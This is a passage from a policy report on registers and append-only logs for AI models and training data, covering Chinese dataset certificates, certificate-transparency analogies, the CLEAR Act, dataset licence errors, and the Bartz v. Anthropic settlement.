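| Software rejects anything that isn't in a log | Yes, in Chrome and many other browsers | Not generally, though model-sharing sites could require logging | Unlikely, because the people affected usually don't download the data |
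| Someone outside can recognise a false entry | Yes, the domain's owner | Yes, if the entry uses the real publisher's name | Rarely |
| Several independent operators run logs | Yes | Possible, but Sigstore's entries go to a single log | Possible |

A large model-sharing site would be the closest equivalent to a browser maker that rejects unlogged certificates. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that these sites should adopt signing first, because the software for building models is still changing quickly. If Hugging Face refused to distribute unlogged models, most publishers would probably log theirs. But people could still download unlogged models elsewhere, and people who use a model over the internet would have no file to check.

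**Recognising a false entry.** A domain's owner knows whether a certificate's simple claim about the domain is true. Similarly, a model publisher can recognise a signature that it didn't make. But often only the developer knows whether a statement about training data is true. More monitors would not solve this, because they would all lack that information.

**Independent operators.** This condition would be much easier to meet. The two million models on Hugging Face would need only about 3% as many entries as Yeti 2022 held when it failed, so universities, companies and public offices could each afford to run a log. Operators would need some way to keep out junk. Certificate logs accept entries only from authorities that browsers trust, because anyone could otherwise flood them with worthless certificates, as Ayer points out. Model publishers have no such authorities, so an operator might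 have to charge a small fee or limit the number of entries per account.

Certificates also expire, and an authority can replace one if a log fails, so certificate logs are not permanent archives. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced plans to shut down logs for certificates that had expired in 2025. A dispute about who made a model, or what data went into it, could begin many years after its release, and a new log entry could not prove the original date. A developer would need to put the record in several logs from the start and keep its own copies of the inclusion proofs and signed tree heads.

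## China's blockchain evidence and dataset certificates

China already combines a registry with tamper-evident records for datasets. In Zhejiang province, a company that wants a dataset certificate first files evidence of the dataset on a blockchain or with a notary. Chinese courts had accepted blockchain evidence for several years before these certificates appeared.

### A web page recorded on two blockchains

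Hangzhou Huatai Yimei, a media company, accused Shenzhen Daotong, a technology company, of publishing one of its articles without permission. Daotong could have deleted the web page before the trial, so Huatai Yimei preserved a copy. Yu (2021), in *How Chinese Courts Review Electronic Evidence Stored on Blockchain?*, describes the procedure:

1. Huatai Yimei sent the page's address to an outside evidence platform.
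2. The platform's software took a screenshot, downloaded the page's source code and recorded the time of each step.
3. The platform packed these files together and computed their SHA-256 hash.
4. It entered the hash in two blockchains, Factom and Bitcoin.

On 27 June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted this evidence and held Daotong liable. It was the first Chinese court to accept blockchain evidence. The judges checked that the platform's owners had no connection with either company, that the software had captured the page reliably, and that the hashes matched.

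Only the last check concerned the blockchains. If the platform had captured a doctored page, the hash would still have matched. Huatai Yimei had little chance to doctor the page, because the platform captured it on its own computers. The court's reasoning about hackers was weaker, since it relied partly on the general view that Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the platform, doesn't get viruses. But the court said judges should decide each case on its facts, and Managing IP's *China patent* reports that the court wanted them to concentrate on where the data came from.

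### Before and after the upload

The Supreme People's Court's *Online Litigation Rules for People's Courts* (2021) took effect across the country on 1 August 2021. China Justice Observer's *China's First National Online Litigation Rules Series-02* (2021) explains the three articles that matter here:

- **Article 16.** If data stored on a blockchain passes a technical check, the court may presume that nobody has altered it since the upload. The other side can rebut this with sufficient evidence.
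- **Article 17.** The other side can argue that the storage was unreliable, for example because of how many computers ran the blockchain and who controlled them.
- **Article 18.** If a party disputes that the data was true before the upload, the court has to examine the question.

The presumption therefore covers roughly what a hash can prove. A Chinese court could presume that a developer's statement about its training data was unaltered, but not that the statement was true. The US presumption for copyright certificates is much broader because it also covers facts that the applicant supplied and nobody checked.

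Article 17 is also useful because a company can call almost any database a blockchain, even one that runs entirely on its own computers. A defendant can raise this in court, but most would need an expert to explain it.

### What a dataset certificate covers

In November 2022 China's patent office, CNIPA, began a pilot for what it calls data intellectual property. Shenzhen issued the first certificates on 9 December, according to the Shenzhen government's notes on its draft registration rules. Mondaq's *Overview of data intellectual property* counts eight provinces and cities in the first group, and the scheme now covers 17. The certificates are for processed datasets rather than raw data, and some of these datasets are for training AI models. In 2025, for example, Shanghai registered a collection of chain-of-thought examples (written-out reasoning), according to the Shanghai government's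 *Lin-gang registers China's first cross-border data IP* (2025).

Provincial and city intellectual property offices examine the applications. Huang, Fan and Song, three researchers at Zhejiang University, list the four criteria that Zhejiang uses:

1. The applicant collected the data lawfully, which includes following the laws on personal information and data security.
2. The applicant processed the data with an algorithm, for instance by cleaning or anonymising it.
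3. The dataset has practical value, such as for research or business decisions.
4. Somebody put intellectual effort into organising it, beyond simply gathering it.

These criteria, particularly the first, require much more of an examiner than US copyright registration does. An examiner can read a contract or a privacy policy, but can't easily tell whether the applicant left out a source.

Zhejiang opened its registration platform in April 2023 and doesn't charge applicants, according to a local newspaper's report on the launch. A draft standard from the Zhejiang Intellectual Property Association (2024) sets out how the evidence platforms should work. An applicant can lodge either the dataset itself or only its hash. Applicants who lodge only the hash must be warned by the platform that any change to the original will make the evidence impossible to verify, a risk that WIPO PROOF's customers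 also had to manage. A platform that closes must give three months' notice. One that sells storage for a fixed term must keep the records searchable for at least three years after the term ends, whereas microbe depositaries have to keep their samples for at least 30 years.

The draft also says that users' searches should not return other people's records. That protects business secrets, but it means outsiders cannot find false entries by monitoring these platforms, the way Google found Symantec's certificates.

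Shanghai, by contrast, examines an application before making a blockchain record. Under the Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's interim rules (2024), the applicant describes the dataset, how it processed the data, and the intended uses, and declares that it owns the rights. The office examines these submissions and publishes a notice, and outsiders have 15 days to object. After that period, the office registers the dataset and records the registration on a blockchain. The certificate lasts three years and can be renewed.

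Zhejiang's blockchain entry shows that the dataset existed before the application, which would help in a dispute over who had it first. A buyer who suspects a forged certificate would get more help from Shanghai's entry, which shows what the office decided. A model registry could easily make both entries.

Shanghai also lets interested parties apply to have a registration revoked, and the office must decide within 30 days. The US Copyright Office has no comparable procedure for outsiders. But an author whose book is in someone else's dataset probably couldn't tell that from a public notice, and so wouldn't know to object.

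### Applications and certificates

By the end of 2025 the pilot regions had received more than 100,000 applications and issued over 48,000 certificates, according to Huang and colleagues. Most of these were in Zhejiang, which had received more than 80,000 applications and issued more than 31,000 certificates by April 2026. Shanghai's register is far smaller, with 1,518 applications and 1,097 certificates by the end of February, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai's data product IP registrations surpass 1,000* (2026). AI and biomedicine made up over 80% of Shanghai's applications.

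Zhejiang has issued certificates for about 39% of its applications and Shanghai for 72%. These figures don't give a refusal rate, because the remaining applications include some that were pending or withdrawn. A temporary backlog probably doesn't explain Zhejiang's low share. The Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang issues data certificates to encourage innovation* (2025) reported over 58,000 applications and 24,000 certificates the previous September, or about 41%. Examiners seem to be stopping or delaying a much larger share of claims than the US Copyright Office, which refused about 2.5% in the mid-twentieth century. The totals don't show how many false claims the examiners catch.

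### 200 hours of copied speech

DataTang, a Beijing company, registered a collection of 1,505 hours of recorded speech. Yinmu, a Shanghai company, copied about 200 hours of it and displayed them on its website to attract users. Chinese law has no specific claim for infringing data intellectual property, so DataTang had to sue on another ground.

The Beijing Internet Court treated the recordings as a trade secret. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that they weren't secret, because the public could already get those 200 hours under a Creative Commons licence that prohibited commercial use. But Yinmu had broken the licence and used DataTang's work to compete for customers, so the appeal court applied the general ban on unfair competition in Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. It upheld damages of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). A Beijing court has also used Article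 2 to protect Douyin's AI model.

Wu (2024), in *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies*, draws a sequence of tests from the case. If a dataset is public and its selection or arrangement is original, copyright should protect it as a compilation. A dataset that people in the field can't readily obtain can be a trade secret. A public dataset without that originality may still receive protection under Article 2, depending on the circumstances.

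The certificate served as prima facie evidence that DataTang had a lawful source for the recordings and a legitimate interest in them. The certificate alone didn't give DataTang an enforceable right, and it didn't settle whether the recordings were secret. According to Mondaq, Beijing registers only undisclosed datasets. If DataTang registered its collection there, the entry was misleading about the part in dispute, and this came out only during litigation.

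A hash of the whole collection would not have matched Yinmu's 200-hour extract. If DataTang had built a Merkle tree from the individual recordings, it could have proved that each recording Yinmu copied was in the registered collection, unless Yinmu had converted the audio to another format.

In the Taobao case, the defendant had systematically extracted and sold business statistics from Business Advisor, an Alibaba service. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court found that this violated trade secret and unfair competition law. It treated the certificate as important evidence that the data had a lawful source, and awarded the full 30 million yuan claimed (about $4.3 million), including punitive damages. The court found serious and deliberate misconduct, which may explain why the award was 300 times larger than DataTang's. The certificate can't explain the difference, since both companies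 had one.

Huang and colleagues conclude that registration makes it easier for a company to prove how it obtained and processed its data, but that whether the company wins still depends on older laws. The two cases support this. Neither court rejected a certificate, so the cases don't show how much evidence a defendant would need to defeat a false one.

### Why companies register datasets

Two surveys in Zhejiang asked certificate holders why they had registered. The first had 823 valid responses from people who registered between May 2023 and April 2024, and the second had 1,049 from January to November 2025. Both drew random samples from every industry and district, and more than 93% of those contacted replied.

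Huang and colleagues work at the provincial research centre for data intellectual property, which ran the surveys with a body attached to the office that grants the certificates. They have an interest in the scheme's success, and respondents may have hesitated to criticise it. The surveys also left out companies that never applied or failed to get a certificate.

Holders' three main motives in 2025 were to develop data products or set standards for them, to improve the company's reputation, and to prevent copying. Only 171 of the 1,049 holders reported any commercial use or transaction, and three-quarters of those had used the data in their own products. Based on the percentages, about 26 reported licensing, 13 reported a transfer, and 24 reported an arrangement that combined the two.

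More than half of the respondents said they would have sold their registered data for less than 100,000 yuan. Yet annual sales of related products and services averaged 4.54 million yuan per dataset, and Huang and colleagues use this figure to estimate a total of about 53 billion yuan for the province. They caution that technology, staff and customer relationships also contributed to these sales. The low asking prices suggest that the data contributed only a small part for most companies.

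A company that registers mainly for its reputation may not care much whether the entry is precise. Lenders and investors should care, because certificates now support loans and can help a company count data as an asset in its accounts. Huang and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on registered or self-reported values could inflate balance sheets.

### False claims in the copyright register

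Officials grant certificates from China's ordinary copyright register after checking only the paperwork. A group of cases that the country's top prosecutors published in April 2026, about a man they call Cui, shows what people can do with such certificates. China IP Law Update's *China’s SPP Releases 2025 Typical Cases of Criminal Intellectual Property Protection* (2026) translates the cases.

From September 2022, Cui looked through shopping sites for popular cartoon images. He traced them, invented descriptions, named an associate as the artist and obtained copyright certificates from the Guizhou provincial copyright office, then sold the "copyrights". Four buyers, who knew the claims were false, searched for online shops using the images and sued them. Settlements and judgments against shops in over ten provinces came to more than 1 million yuan.

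One buyer, Fu, sued a department store in Henan on 13 March 2024 over a picture of a little bear, asking for 10,000 yuan. On 15 April, in a small-claims procedure, the court relied on his certificate and awarded him 700 yuan. Few shops would have hired a lawyer to contest such a small sum. In late 2025 courts convicted Cui, the associate and the four buyers of fraud. The associate received a suspended sentence, and the others received prison terms ranging from two years and four months to three years and five months.

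Undoing the judgments has taken longer. By April 2026, prosecutors in Henan had recommended retrials in 39 cases. The courts had agreed to 21 and reversed seven judgments, including the one about the bear. The prosecutors had also filed 14 formal appeals, and in nine of them the courts had ordered retrials or suspended the judgments.

An append-only log would have accepted Cui's entries too, but it might have helped the investigators, who found related lawsuits by searching court records for the same plaintiffs and the same bear. If the log had been public and searchable by name, anyone who searched it could have seen that one supposed artist was credited with many popular images.

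In a second case, described in Chang Tsi & Partners' *Preventing Malicious Copyright Litigation Through Timely Registration* (2025), a man named Gao sued a Shenzhen company over a picture on its products. He had registered the picture in April 2024, and his certificate listed its completion date as December 2011, when he was 14. The court found the same picture online from 2009. Gao then said he had drawn it in 2009, or perhaps 2008. When the court asked him to draw it again, the result looked quite different. He tried to withdraw the case, but the court refused and dismissed his claim, and the appeal court upheld the decision.

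The register could show that Gao made his claim in 2024, but the 2011 date in it came only from him. Entries in a model log would also have one date from the log and one from the developer, and software that displays an entry should clearly distinguish them.

We can't tell from these cases how common false claims are in a register that takes millions of entries a year. Prosecutors choose cases to serve as examples, and law firms write about cases that make registration look worthwhile. None of the ten cases in the prosecutors' collection involved a dataset certificate, but the certificate scheme is much newer, and a stolen dataset is harder to notice than a stolen cartoon. China's copyright centre now uses AI to compare new applications with earlier works. This may catch straightforward copies of registered works, but it wouldn't have caught Cui if the original artists had never registered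 their work.

### A competing register for data property

China's National Data Administration, founded in 2023, is building a separate national register. It published draft rules in April 2026 and the final guidelines for data property registration (2026) on 4 July. MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) describes the aim as reducing repeated compliance checks and making data trading cheaper.

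The register covers both raw and processed data, and divides data property into the rights to hold data, use it, and supply it to others. Several companies can have the same right to the same data. A certificate therefore doesn't mean that its holder was first or is the only owner, so companies have much less reason to rush to register.

| | Shanghai's data intellectual property register | National data property register |
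|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Processed data products | Raw data, data products and services |
| Who examines | The city's intellectual property office | Approved public bodies or companies |
| Public notice before registration | 15 days | 5 working days |
| Form of the record | Blockchain | "Tamper-proof" record in a national system |
| Length of registration | 3 years, renewable | Usually up to 5 years, renewable |

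Applicants submit a sample of the data, a description, and documents showing where the data came from. Examiners must give all three a "reasonable and prudent" review, normally within ten working days, not counting the time for public notice and objections. Anyone who disputes an existing entry can file an objection with evidence. If the registrar's answer doesn't satisfy both sides, they can go to court, or to arbitration if they have agreed to it. The registrar must then carry out the result, whereas American courts generally can't make the Copyright Office do the same.

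The rule on data collected automatically from public sources is likely to interest AI developers most. A company can register the rights to hold and use such data if it didn't break into a network, disrupt a service, defeat effective technical protections or harm anyone's lawful interests. It can also register the right to supply products made from the data if they don't substantially replace the source's own products. It is hard to decide in ten working days whether a language model substantially replaces the websites it was trained on. People's Daily (2026) reported in October that detailed standards for reviewing this kind of data were still missing and that few examiners understood both data and law.

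Zhang, a law professor at Wuhan University, had argued in a 2025 article on the structure of data registration that registrars should check only the paperwork and respond to obvious warning signs, while separate service companies investigate the substance. This would make registration faster and spare registrars judgments they are badly placed to make. But Cui got his certificates through a paperwork check, and service companies that depend on applicants for their fees might not investigate thoroughly. The guidelines instead make registrars legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries. A registrar that seriously breaks the rules, for instance by knowingly accepting an invalid claim, can lose its place on the approved list and may have to pay compensation.

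The guidelines require a tamper-proof record but don't specify how to make one. They don't mention blockchains, published tree heads or independent copies. Without a safeguard of this kind, outsiders would have to trust the national system's operator not to change an entry. If a company's certificate differs from the system's record, the record prevails, so an unnoticed change to the record could deprive the company of its rights.

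Supplying a fingerprint of the data, such as a hash, is voluntary. Without one, a company gets a certificate tied to little more than a name, a description and a sample. The company could later attach that certificate to different data of the same kind, and a buyer would struggle to prove the switch. Many companies also update their datasets daily. Because a hash covers only one version, they would need to log a new one with each update, but the renewal procedure runs on a cycle of up to five years and doesn't require this.

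The rules cover registrar closures better than those of most of the older registries. A registrar that wants to stop must give six months' notice and transfer all its records to another registrar, and its certificates remain valid. The April draft, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration (Trial)* (2026), required only two months' notice and would have let a surviving company keep the records itself.

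The draft prohibited registrars from supplying data for profit, but the final version is weaker. It prohibits them only from using their position for improper gain, acting in ways that compromise their impartiality, or registering their own data with themselves. The first three registrars, in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, are all data exchanges, which run marketplaces for data. An exchange gains from having more registered data to trade, so it has some reason to approve doubtful applications. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told Xinhua (2026) that allowing both public bodies and companies to register data would balance neutrality with a lively market.

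The national system began trial operation on 11 September 2026 and published 56 certificates on its first day. According to TMTPost (2026), the official in charge of policy, Luan Jie, said it would address the confusion caused by several registers having different standards and often not recognising one another's certificates. For now, the national system is an additional register alongside the existing ones. A company can hold a data intellectual property certificate from Zhejiang while a competitor registers property rights in the same data in Shenzhen. The guidelines let registrars simplify their checks for data that another scheme has already reviewed to the same standard, but they don't specify which certificate takes precedence if the two conflict.

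## Government registers for models and training data

China's data registers mainly serve companies that want to prove their claim to data, sell it or borrow against it. Governments elsewhere have considered using registers to learn which powerful models exist and who is responsible for them, and to let authors find out whether a developer has used their work.

### Registering a model before release

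McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed in *AI Model Registries* (2024) that national governments keep databases of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. They compared these databases with the registers governments already keep of companies, drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials. For example, anyone who wants to sue a company can look up in a company register the name of a person who can accept the legal papers.

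A developer would register each new model before deploying it, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include:

- who developed the model and whether its weights are public
- its size, its general design, and the hardware and computation used to train it
- the amount, type and provenance of its training data
- the results of any tests the developer had run
- how the developer protects the model and monitors its use after release

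The registry would not license models or set safety standards. McKernon and colleagues wanted it to be "pragmatically confidential and secure" because much of the information is commercially sensitive. This confidentiality would leave fewer people able to notice a false entry. A government could still regularly publish a tree head covering the secret entries, which would at least stop it from changing them later without detection.

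The main means of enforcement would be a rule that other companies may use only registered models, so a developer that failed to register would lose its customers. Fines, set as a percentage of annual turnover, would be secondary. Chrome applies similar pressure by rejecting certificates that aren't in a log. But Chrome checks every certificate automatically, whereas a hospital buying an AI service would probably look up the model by name. The recommended contents of the register don't include a hash of the weights.

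Governments have since adopted parts of this idea. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes at 10^25 training operations. The Commission must publish a list of these models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers or have a model withdrawn from the market. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to file with its internet regulator. An app built on a filed model must display the model's name and filing number, which is close to the rule McKernon and colleagues proposed for other companies.

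In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model, though the state doesn't keep a register of models.

### The CLEAR Act

In February 2026, US senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced a bill to create a register of training data. The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, would require anyone who uses a dataset to train or release a generative model to send a notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The notice would contain a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each copyrighted work in the dataset, plus the dataset's web address if it is publicly available online. The Office would put all the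 notices in a public database.

The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and some older sound recordings. That would leave out most blog posts, photographs and foreign books. A developer would also have to work out which of its files contain registered works. The copyright register lists titles, authors and numbers rather than hashes, and the Office has discarded many of the deposited copies that software could have compared with the files.

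The deadline depends on when the developer first uses or releases the model. Suppose Congress had passed the bill on 1 January 2027:

1. The Act would take effect 180 days later, on 30 June 2027.
2. From then on, a developer would have to file at least 30 days before releasing a new model or using it commercially, even inside its own company.
3. The Register would have until 27 December 2027 to issue rules on what a notice must contain.
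4. Developers of older models would have to file within 30 days of those rules, or by 26 January 2028 at the latest.

A developer planning to release a model on 1 August 2027 would therefore have to file by 2 July, possibly months before the Register had specified the form of the notice.

If a developer didn't file, the owner of a work it had used could sue. The court could impose a civil penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, order the developer to stop using the work until it filed, and make it pay the owner's legal fees. The penalties would go to the Copyright Office rather than the owner, and no developer could owe more than $2.5 million a year. At $5,000 each, 500 failures would reach that limit, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which supports the bill, said in *Council for Innovation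 Promotion Applauds Introduction* (2026) that it wanted to make sure the penalties would deter developers from ignoring the law.

The bill has no separate penalty for an inaccurate notice. A court might decide that a notice omitting a novel is not the notice the law requires, but the novelist would first have to discover the omission. The public database would show her only what the developer had chosen to report, and the bill has no provision for checking the notice against the dataset.

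The CLEAR Act was not law in early December 2026. AIP's bill tracker, *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026), lists only the bill's introduction, with one co-sponsor. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) cites a November report by the Congressional Research Service, which found that federal copyright law still applies to AI through existing doctrine rather than AI-specific legislation. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

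Giella also describes the TRAIN Act, a rival bill that would let copyright owners obtain a developer's training records to check whether their work was used. This would suit authors who already suspect that it was, and developers wouldn't have to list millions of works that nobody asks about. Under either bill, the information would be more useful to authors if unlicensed training infringes copyright, which courts are still deciding. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI on this question.

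### Public summaries in Europe and California

The EU and California already require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The European Commission issued its template for these summaries in July 2025. California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and lists twelve items for developers to cover, including whether they bought or licensed the data and when they collected it.

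| | CLEAR Act (a bill) | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual works | A summary of each registered work | Not listed | Not listed, but the developer says whether the data includes copyrighted material |
| Sources | Web address of the dataset, if public | Main datasets, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken (fewer for small companies) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
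| Where to find it | Copyright Office database | Published by the developer | The developer's website |
| Older models | Covered | Until August 2027 to comply, if released before August 2025 | Covered if released since January 2022 |
| Maximum penalty | $2.5 million a year | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated |

An author can't reliably use either kind of summary to find out whether a particular book is in the training data. Even if the EU summary names a website that hosts pirated books, it doesn't list which books the developer took.

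Companies' summaries under California's AB 2013 have been general. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, describe their data in broad categories such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. In December 2025, xAI sued California, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. The trade-secret argument resembles the one that Valancourt Books won over its paper copies, though AB 2013 requires a description of the data rather than the data itself.

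The Swiss universities behind Apertus, a language model with public weights, disclosed much more. They published a summary using the EU template and released the software that prepares the model's training data, so outsiders can check much of the summary.

For most commercial models, outsiders can check whether a summary covers the required topics but not whether it is true. The preamble to the AI Act says EU officials should monitor whether developers meet the requirement without checking the training data work by work. AB 2013 doesn't provide for audits either. Cryptographic proofs could let a developer answer questions about particular documents without publishing the rest of the training data, but neither law requires them.

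A smaller weakness is that developers publish these summaries themselves, so they can also edit them. If each version's hash went into an append-only log, a developer that reported a source in January could not later deny having reported it.

### Missing and wrong dataset licences

Even an honest developer may not know whether it has permission to use its data. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) checked more than 1,800 text datasets against their original sources. They found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets and that licence error rates exceeded 50%. Many of the wrong labels were more permissive than the creator's own terms, so a developer that relied on one could break the licence without knowing it.

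Correcting the labels would not be enough, because a dataset's licence can differ from the licences of the material inside it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024) examined nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. If a student collects subtitles from a video site that bans commercial use and releases them under a licence that permits anything, a developer that checks only that licence will think it can use the subtitles in a product.

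Licence conditions also disappear later, when models are built into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets and models into software projects and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms.

Permission can also change over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains that supply major training datasets. Within about a year, sites had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. A developer accused of ignoring these instructions would need to show what the file contained on the day the page was collected. A hash logged that day would be good evidence if the developer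 had kept a copy of the file.

A log would preserve a licence entry even if it was wrong. Anyone logging a licence should therefore also record where they found it, so that others can check the original.

### Pirated books and the copyright register

The copyright register helped determine who would share the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but allowed a trial over Anthropic's downloads from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Publishers Weekly reported that Anthropic was believed to have copied up to seven million books from them. The parties settled in August 2025.

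The settlement covers 482,460 books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the tests that a book had to pass:

- It had an ISBN, the standard book number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
- The owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The owner also registered it either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

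The table applies the last two tests to a book that Anthropic downloaded on, for example, 1 July 2021.

| Published | Registered | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | March 2015 | Yes |
| January 2015 | May 2020 | No, because more than five years had passed |
| January 2018 | August 2021 | No, because it was after the download and too long after publication |
| 15 May 2021 | 20 July 2021 | Yes, because it was within three months of publication |

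The number of books on the final list is about 7% of the number of files Anthropic was thought to have downloaded. Those files include duplicates and books without a standard number, so it doesn't follow that 93% of authors lost out by failing to register.

The five-year test comes from a legal presumption that US law gives to prompt registrations. If the case had gone to trial, the authors could have used the certificates as evidence of ownership and validity for hundreds of thousands of books, instead of proving both for each book. The other timing test determines who can claim statutory damages. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book before costs, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750.

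A register that largely accepts what applicants write therefore determined who could share a very large sum. The timing test reduced the risk of fraud, because nobody could qualify by registering someone else's old book after hearing about the lawsuit. A model log would give similar protection if courts considered only entries made before a dispute began.

Some authors and publishers objected to the tests. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, joined those asking the court to include more books. Publishers outside the United States often have little reason to register there. The court rejected the objections because owners of unlisted books can still sue Anthropic separately. But an owner without a timely registration would have to prove an actual loss, and that loss may be smaller than a lawyer's fee.

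The register was better for identifying books than for finding their owners. Each book on the list had its own registration number, which prevented double counting. But the settlement's administrator also used records from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, Amazon and a commercial ISBN database to find addresses. The administrator sent notices for 99.98% of the books, and by April 2026 somebody had claimed 91.3% of the books.

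Anthropic also stated in the settlement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Outsiders have no way to check this. A dataset commitment logged before release would have let them check only if Anthropic could also show that the commitment matched the data it used.

### Authors, publishers and the first payments

A registration names a claimant but doesn't specify how an author and a publisher should divide settlement money. In the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, they could accept a standard split for trade books, but the division for educational books depended on their contract. Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, reported problems after claimants received notices showing their shares. Some publishers had claimed 100% of the payment for a book. The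 Authors Guild (2026), which represents writers, called these claims errors and said in September that the publishers were correcting them. Macmillan later changed its position on educational works and accepted a 50% split, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026), guidance from the TAA, an association of textbook and academic authors.

If the claimants can't agree, a court-appointed official makes a final decision using their publishing contracts. Logging hashes of those contracts at signing would have shown whether a document was genuine, but it would probably have settled few of these disputes, because the parties usually disagree about what the contract means or have lost it.

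The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed by the authors' lawyers on 2 September, shows how they calculated the first payment:

1. Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion, and the fund would hold about $1.083 billion with interest.
2. After legal fees and other costs, about $991 million would be available.
3. Claimants had come forward for 449,731 books, or 93% of the list, which gave $2,203.56 for each.

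Anthropic owes a final $450 million by 25 September 2027, or sooner if it raises enough money from investors. This payment should add roughly $930 per book, after legal fees and before interest.

The lawyers had promised the first payments by 15 November 2026 for books whose claimants agreed. On 13 November, the administrator gave claimants until 20 November to flag books that shouldn't be in the first distribution. The TAA's guidance of 18 November postponed disputed claims until after Thanksgiving. So the first payments were running late, even though the court had approved the settlement four months earlier and no author had filed a valid appeal. The two pending appeals came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees.

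### Control of the Copyright Office

The CLEAR Act would let the Register of Copyrights decide what a notice about training data must contain. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, has been fighting President Trump's attempt to dismiss her since May 2025. The Librarian of Congress normally appoints the Register. Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025 and Perlmutter two days later, just after her Office published a draft report on AI training. Perlmutter told the Senate that the report concluded that training is likely to be fair use in some circumstances but not in others (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026).

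Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a Senate-confirmed Librarian could dismiss her and that Todd Blanche, the Justice Department official Trump had installed as acting Librarian, didn't qualify. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*, the administration replied that the Library has substantial executive functions, and that both the Constitution and a law on filling vacancies allowed Trump's actions.

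A district judge refused to reinstate Perlmutter during the case, but in September 2025 an appeals court reinstated her by two votes to one. Judge Florence Pan thought Trump had apparently dismissed Perlmutter because he disagreed with the AI report. If so, she wrote, the dismissal would be "a grave intrusion" into the powers of Congress (The Washington Times, 2025). Judge Justin Walker dissented, arguing that the Register exercises executive power, for example by issuing copyright registrations. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let Perlmutter stay in office for now but said its order was not a ruling on the merits (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026).

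In August Perlmutter asked the appeals court to block her dismissal, relying on a June decision that had protected a Federal Reserve governor (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). The administration argued that the decision didn't entitle her to stay (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

Congress may settle the question for future Registers through H.R. 6028, which the House passed by voice vote on 8 June 2026. Under the bill, Congress would choose the Librarian, and the president would choose the Register with the Senate's approval. According to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026), supporters of separating the Office from the Library regard much of the Office's work as executive because it administers the copyright laws. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on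 the responsible House committee, supported the bill after winning changes to it. He said in the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *House Passes Legislative Branch Improvements Legislation* (2026) that the revised bill would keep the Office in the legislative branch and require the Register to consult the Librarian before doing anything that affected the Library's access to deposited copies.

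The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. It argues in an article republished by Techdirt that each president would choose a Register who shared their policies, and that copyright companies would lobby harder over the choice. It also says the Library's duty to preserve knowledge and make it available is a useful counterweight to those companies, and complains that the House held no hearings. The Library Copyright Alliance warned in December 2025 that rushing the bill could threaten copyright deposit.

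Both sides have a reasonable argument about accountability. The present system left it unclear who could dismiss the Register, and the bill would settle this by giving the president more influence over the Office. The bill could also make false registrations harder to remove, because it would write into law the *Brownstein* court's view that the Office belongs to the legislative branch. The House sent the bill to the Senate, where it needs support from both parties to overcome a filibuster. Like the CLEAR Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it hasn't passed.

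If the CLEAR Act's database were an append-only log, a new Register could not delete or rewrite a developer's notice without being detected. But a Register who wanted to help developers could still accept a one-line summary as "sufficiently detailed".

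## Disputes over who made a model

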